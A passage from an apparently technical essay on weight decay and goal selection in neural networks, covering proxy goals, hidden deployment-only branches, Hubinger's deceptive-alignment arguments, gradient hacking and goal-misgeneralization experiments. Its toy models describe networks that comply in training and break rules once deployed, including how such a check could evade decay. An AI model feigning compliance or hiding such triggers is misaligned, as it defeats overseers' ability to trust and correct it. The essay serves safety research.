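|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 20% |
| 1.1 | 35 | 45% |
| 1.01 | 346 | 49.5% |

For comparison, λt was 15 in the illustrative pretraining run and 0.001 in the fine-tuning run. With two weights per goal, a proxy with half the squared norm of the intended goal could take over during pretraining, but one with a 10% advantage could not. With three weights per goal, neither could take over from such a small start, however long training lasted.

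The goals also have to fit the training data almost equally well. Suppose the proxy gives the wrong answer on 1% of the training examples, with two weights per goal, ρ = 2 and λ = 0.001. The proxy's share of the score then never rises above about 1.2%, because its errors soon outweigh the saving in norm.

Cleanup is an imperfect precedent for goal drift because it removed weights that had become redundant, after a long period in which the training loss helped build the general circuit. Ungrokking is a closer match, since it shows that under weight decay networks can lose a correct rule that still fits all their remaining data. But the alternative there was memorizing a small dataset, which can require a much smaller norm than a general rule. Two goals that both draw on concepts the network already represents might differ very little in norm, in which case any drift between them would be slow.

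### Machinery that training never uses

Another argument is that weight decay may act as a safeguard. Suppose a network contains a check for whether training is over, and a branch that changes its behavior once the check succeeds. If the branch affects no training output, weight decay can shrink its weights without increasing the training loss.

The mouse can illustrate this. Let one part of its network give each move the score wg, where g is the progress that the move makes toward the corner. Let a separate branch add

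v·max(0, ux − b)

to the score of some harmful move. Here x is a signal that is at most 1 in training and equals 3 in deployment, meaning use after training. With u = 1, b = 2 and v = 10, the branch outputs 0 on every training input and 10 in deployment.

The branch's hidden unit outputs zero throughout training, so the training loss has zero gradient with respect to u, v and b, and only weight decay can change them. If all three decay, the branch's output in deployment falls as 10·exp(−2λt), reaching 1.35 at λt = 1. If b is exempt from decay, as biases usually are, the unit's input in deployment is 3·exp(−λt) − 2. This input reaches zero at λt = 0.41, after which the branch outputs zero in deployment too.

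Weight decay removes the hidden branch but shrinks the weight w only slightly, because w affects every training example. If the right move always has g = 1 and a target score of 1, w settles at 1/(1 + λ), or 0.999 for λ = 0.001. The mouse therefore keeps its proxy goal and still goes to the corner in every maze, including mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. The training loss does not depend on how that goal extends to new inputs.

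Weight decay would also erase a useful branch that training never exercised, such as a rule to stop when a person blocks the way. For a similar reason, training did not push the transformers that answered two-step questions to store second copies of facts that appeared only outside those questions.

The safeguard also takes time to work, so a brief fine-tuning run would leave the branch almost intact. It also requires the branch to be completely inactive during training, because under AdamW even a tiny gradient can outweigh decay if it is consistent.

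### When a check shares weights with useful computation

One objection is that a check could survive if every weight it used also did useful work. For example, the check might run in a different part of the network on each input, so that no part is idle throughout training. Defenders of the safeguard reply that choosing the location would itself require weights, and that nothing in training seems to encourage such an arrangement.

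But it could arise without such encouragement. A network might learn to work as an interpreter, with each group of layers able to carry out any instruction in some internal language. If the language had loops, the number of repetitions would vary from input to input, so the same instruction would run in different layers. All those layers would be in constant use, even if one instruction tested a condition that was never true in training. The network would still have to store that instruction somewhere, though, and if deleting it changed no training output, decay could shrink any weights that stored only that instruction.

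A check is hardest to remove when it isn't a separate component. Suppose a network rates risky plans by multiplying their chance of success by a weight w = 10, and compares the result with a sure gain of 1 from following its instructions. In training, breaking the rules never has more than a 5% chance of success, so its rating is at most 0.5 and the network complies. In deployment, the chance is 50%, so the rating is 5 and the network breaks the rules.

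If the network uses w only to rate rule-breaking, no training choice depends on its exact value, so it decays. At λt = 1.6 it falls below 2, and from then on the network complies in deployment too. But if the same weight also rates ordinary plans, and training includes cases where a plan with a 30% chance of success should beat the sure gain, w has to stay above 3.3. The network then still breaks rules in deployment, because it rates doing so at 1.67 or more. Decay can't remove this behavior without making the network get those training cases wrong.

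### Goals pursued through feigned compliance

Deceptive alignment is a hypothetical situation in which a network behaves as intended during training because it has worked out that this will help it pursue a different goal later. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that a preference for simplicity would favor such networks.

Hubinger assumed that training is varied enough that a network must fully understand what earns reward in order to do well. Several kinds of network could then behave identically in training. In a simplified picture, each consists of knowledge of the world, a procedure for planning and an objective. All of them need much the same knowledge and planning ability, so the difference in cost lies in the objective:

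| Kind of network | What its objective has to specify |
|---|---|
| Has the intended goal built in | The whole intended goal |
| Looks up the intended goal in its own knowledge | A pointer that picks out the right thing in every case |
| Feigns compliance | Any simple long-term goal |

The intended goal takes more to encode as it becomes more complex, and a reliable pointer to it can be complicated too. A simple long-term goal takes the same amount to encode whatever the task, so for a complicated enough task Hubinger expects feigned compliance to require the least.

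A network that feigns compliance also has to reason from its own goal to the behavior that training rewards. Hubinger replied to this objection by arguing that the network computes the result of this reasoning in its activations each time it runs and needn't store it in its weights. The extra reasoning makes the network slower, so a preference for fast computation would count against it, but Hubinger doubts that a strong preference for speed would be practical. In one set of translation experiments, the smallest models that could fit the training data had the worst test loss.

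Hubinger thought deceptive alignment was the most likely default but was unsure how strong the preference for it would be, and contrasted a gap of 10 bits with one of 10,000 bits. Musat's theorem about norm and program length is too coarse to detect gaps of this size in a long program.

Ranking goals by norm can also give a different order from ranking them by program length, because a feature with larger values needs less weight to have the same effect. A complicated goal can therefore add little to the norm if training has already made the network represent it strongly. A network trained to follow instructions may well represent what its instructions mean this strongly, in which case a pointer to them would need only small weights.

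### Would a hidden goal last?

A network that feigned compliance would behave the same way in training whatever its hidden goal was, so different goals would fit the training data equally well, as the drift argument requires. Hubinger noted that only regularization would then still act on the goal. If the goal of making paperclips required weights with a slightly larger norm than the goal of making staples, decay could gradually replace the paperclip goal with the staple goal, provided that the weights had a path between them.

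By the same reasoning, weight decay could favor compliance, because a network might reduce its norm further by dropping its hidden goal and simply aiming to do what training rewards. If so, a network that had to feign compliance for long enough would end up complying as an end in itself. This would reduce the norm only if specifying what training rewards took no more norm than specifying a hidden goal, and Hubinger argues that it takes more. Even then, the network would do what its designers intended only if the reward matched their intentions. A network that understood its own training might also act to keep its weights from changing, a hypothetical strategy that researchers call gradient hacking.

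### The cost of the extra reasoning

Critics of the case for deceptive alignment object that the extra reasoning does cost weights. A network can't reason from a hidden goal to good training behavior without circuits that do so, and every circuit constrains the weights. Feigned compliance has the smaller norm only if

cost of the hidden goal + cost of reasoning from it to compliance < cost of specifying what training rewards.

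In Hubinger's argument, the middle term is nearly zero because the network needs a general ability to plan anyway. If that ability can take the hidden goal as an input, the goal may require only a few extra connections. If training can produce good behavior without general planning, the hidden goal requires its own planner, and weight decay should favor the more direct network. The weight-counting and program-length arguments therefore differ mainly over how much machinery the two kinds of network would share.

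A network without loops needs extra weights for extra steps of reasoning, but a looped network, or a language model that writes out its reasoning, can reuse the same weights. Hubinger's distinction between weights and activations is therefore more convincing for systems that can reuse weights in this way.

Hubinger's earlier essay *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* examined whether a preference for small, fast circuits would rule out deception. In an ordinary case it might, since a deceptive circuit has to spend time checking whether training is over. But suppose the smallest circuit for some set of tasks works by searching for a good policy and then running it, and the search finds a deceptive policy for one of the tasks. Hubinger combined the tasks into one and showed that the smallest circuit for the combined task is then deceptive on some inputs. One reader objected that the smallest circuit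 might contain finished policies instead of searching for them. Another pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception, so it would work for any other behavior.

Both sides also count possible networks. Hubinger argued that there are many ways to feign compliance, because almost any long-term goal could motivate it. Critics answer that far more weight settings omit the unnecessary reasoning that feigning requires. They add that short parallel circuits can fit into a network in more ways than a long serial one. For example, a circuit that needs ten consecutive layers has 11 possible positions in a 20-layer network, while two independent five-layer circuits have 16 × 16 = 256 possible combinations of positions.

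These counts matter for what random weights would compute, but not directly for weight decay. If the serial circuit and the parallel pair each use ten weights of size 1, both have a squared norm of 10, and weight decay penalizes them equally. Likewise, adding a million more possible hidden goals doesn't change the smallest norm that any of them requires.

### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments with trained agents can at least show which goals networks acquire when several fit the training data. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that earn reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used 100,000 training levels, all with the coin at the right-hand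 end.

When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran skillfully to the end of the level, a proxy goal, and generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. As in the small model of two goals, a few examples that separate the goals can matter more than any preference for one over the other.

Different parts of an agent can also learn different proxies. These agents had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward, on top of shared layers. The critic's estimate was highest at the end of the level, and seeing the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let agents pass through the end wall, the actor went through all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic valued the position just in front of it most. The actor had apparently learned to move right,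 while the critic had learned to value the wall. In a case like this, the whole network's parameter norm can't be matched with a single goal.

Langosco and colleagues suggested that agents may learn a proxy because it relies on features that the network favors or because it provides more frequent feedback than the intended goal. In another game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless. One explanation, which doesn't involve the norm, is that keys were the scarce item in training, so collecting them was a good guide to reward.

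There is also no sign that weight decay influenced these results. The researchers used the Adam optimizer and an entropy bonus, which rewards variety in the agent's actions, but their published settings include no weight decay.

### Color, shape and the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line placed at random in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which looks like a preference for color over shape.

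In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) traced an apparent preference for shape to a more specific cause, the color channel the agent used. They started from the same code, simplified the maze and trained more than 1,000 agents. A computer represents yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either channel. Agents that had apparently learned to use the green channel preferred a green line to a yellow gem.

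Which channel an agent used depended partly on chance. When the researchers trained 100 agents on black backgrounds, changing only the random seed, the agents split about evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one, though many had no strong preference. The seed determined both the starting weights and the training mazes, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Minimum-norm solutions of much simpler models offer a useful comparison. The yellow line is equally bright in both channels. In a linear model with one weight per channel, the minimum-norm solution would therefore use both channels equally, and every agent would end up the same. If each channel's coefficient is instead a product of two weights, every division between the channels has the same norm, so the starting weights determine the division. The agents' preferences vary widely, which looks more like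 the second case, but this variation could also arise if training did not favor small norms at all.

A different random seed can occasionally produce an agent with a very unusual preference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A comparison of goals with and without weight decay would therefore need many seeds to show that decay caused a difference.

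### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how earlier training affects later goals. Their agents learned to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Twelve agents trained on a single object. Copies of these then trained on a second object, adding 96 agents for a total of 108.

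The researchers tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including some with colors or shapes it had never seen, for 100 episodes per pair. To check whether an agent's choices were coherent, they gave each object a score based on some of the pairs and used the scores to predict the agent's choices on the rest. The scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object 89.73% of the time, even though training had not required consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects.

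Shape influenced these agents more than color, the opposite of the 89% preference for the yellow gem. Brown and Young attribute the influence of shape to a known tendency of convolutional networks. But the agents of Langosco and colleagues were convolutional too, so this tendency can't by itself explain why the results differ. The two experiments differed in architecture, objects and how the objects appeared on screen.

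The agent still valued the first goal's features after the second stage of training, even when the second goal didn't have them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned to value the second goal's new feature less than it otherwise would have.

To explain these effects, Brown and Young built a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. In a simplified form that treats all features alike, training on a goal changes the list of feature values z to

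z + ((V − φ·z)/‖φ‖²)φ,

where φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 elsewhere, and V is the value that the goal has to reach. This is the same projection that gradient descent without decay performs in a linear model, so anything the new goal doesn't constrain remains.

With V = 1 and all values starting at zero, the model gives:

| Training | Red | Cross | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
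| Red cross, then black cross | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The middle row reproduces all three effects. Red keeps its value, the shared cross shape gains value, and black gains only half as much as it would without the earlier training.

If weight decay acted on these feature values as it does on the weights of a linear model, the effects of the agent's earlier training would gradually fade. During long training on black crosses, the middle row would approach the bottom row, with the difference shrinking as exp(−λt). By λt = 0.69, the value of red would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. This is only a suggestion for an experiment, because real decay would act on the network's 4.8 million weights, and the feature values are a summary of its behavior.

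The model doesn't fully explain the agents' preferences either. A version that ignored the order of training predicted them almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. Each agent was also trained with only one random seed, although the many similar training sequences partly make up for this.

Brown and Young's published settings likewise include an entropy bonus but no weight decay. With grokking in mind, Brown and Young suggest that much longer training might reduce the influence of both early goals and favored features. Their experiments don't test this, since each training stage in the maze lasted only 3 million steps.

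### Separating decay from other influences

Other work on unintended goals has varied the training data or other forms of regularization. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training on randomly generated mazes with methods that concentrate on mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. These methods were more robust against proxy goals, though they didn't always find the policy the theory calls for. They work by making the difference between the intended goal and the proxy matter more in training, whereas weight decay acts when training doesn't settle which of the two the agent learns.

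Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on a wide range of unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tried different learning schedules to look for other solutions to the same narrow task. No strong run had better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning helped predict its alignment scores afterward, which suggests that the starting model influences the result. These tests measure a model's answers and don't show whether it has a coherent goal.

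*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* compares four kinds of regularization, none of which is weight decay. Two penalize departures from a reference model, one in output probabilities and the other in internal features. The third steers the model during training with an internal direction associated with malicious behavior, and the fourth mixes in ordinary instruction data. The fourth worked best overall when the researchers chose the data by how much aligned and misaligned models differed in predicting it.

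None of these studies varied weight decay while measuring which goal a network pursued. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger proposed similar experiments that would train models with different regularization and compare how well their goals match the training objective. Brown and Young's mazes would suit such a test. In their published settings, each stage takes about 469,000 gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.0001. Over that many steps, decoupled decay with λ = 0.1 would shrink a weight to about 0.9% of its size if no gradient updates opposed it, so the test could show whether decay during the second stage weakens the first goal.
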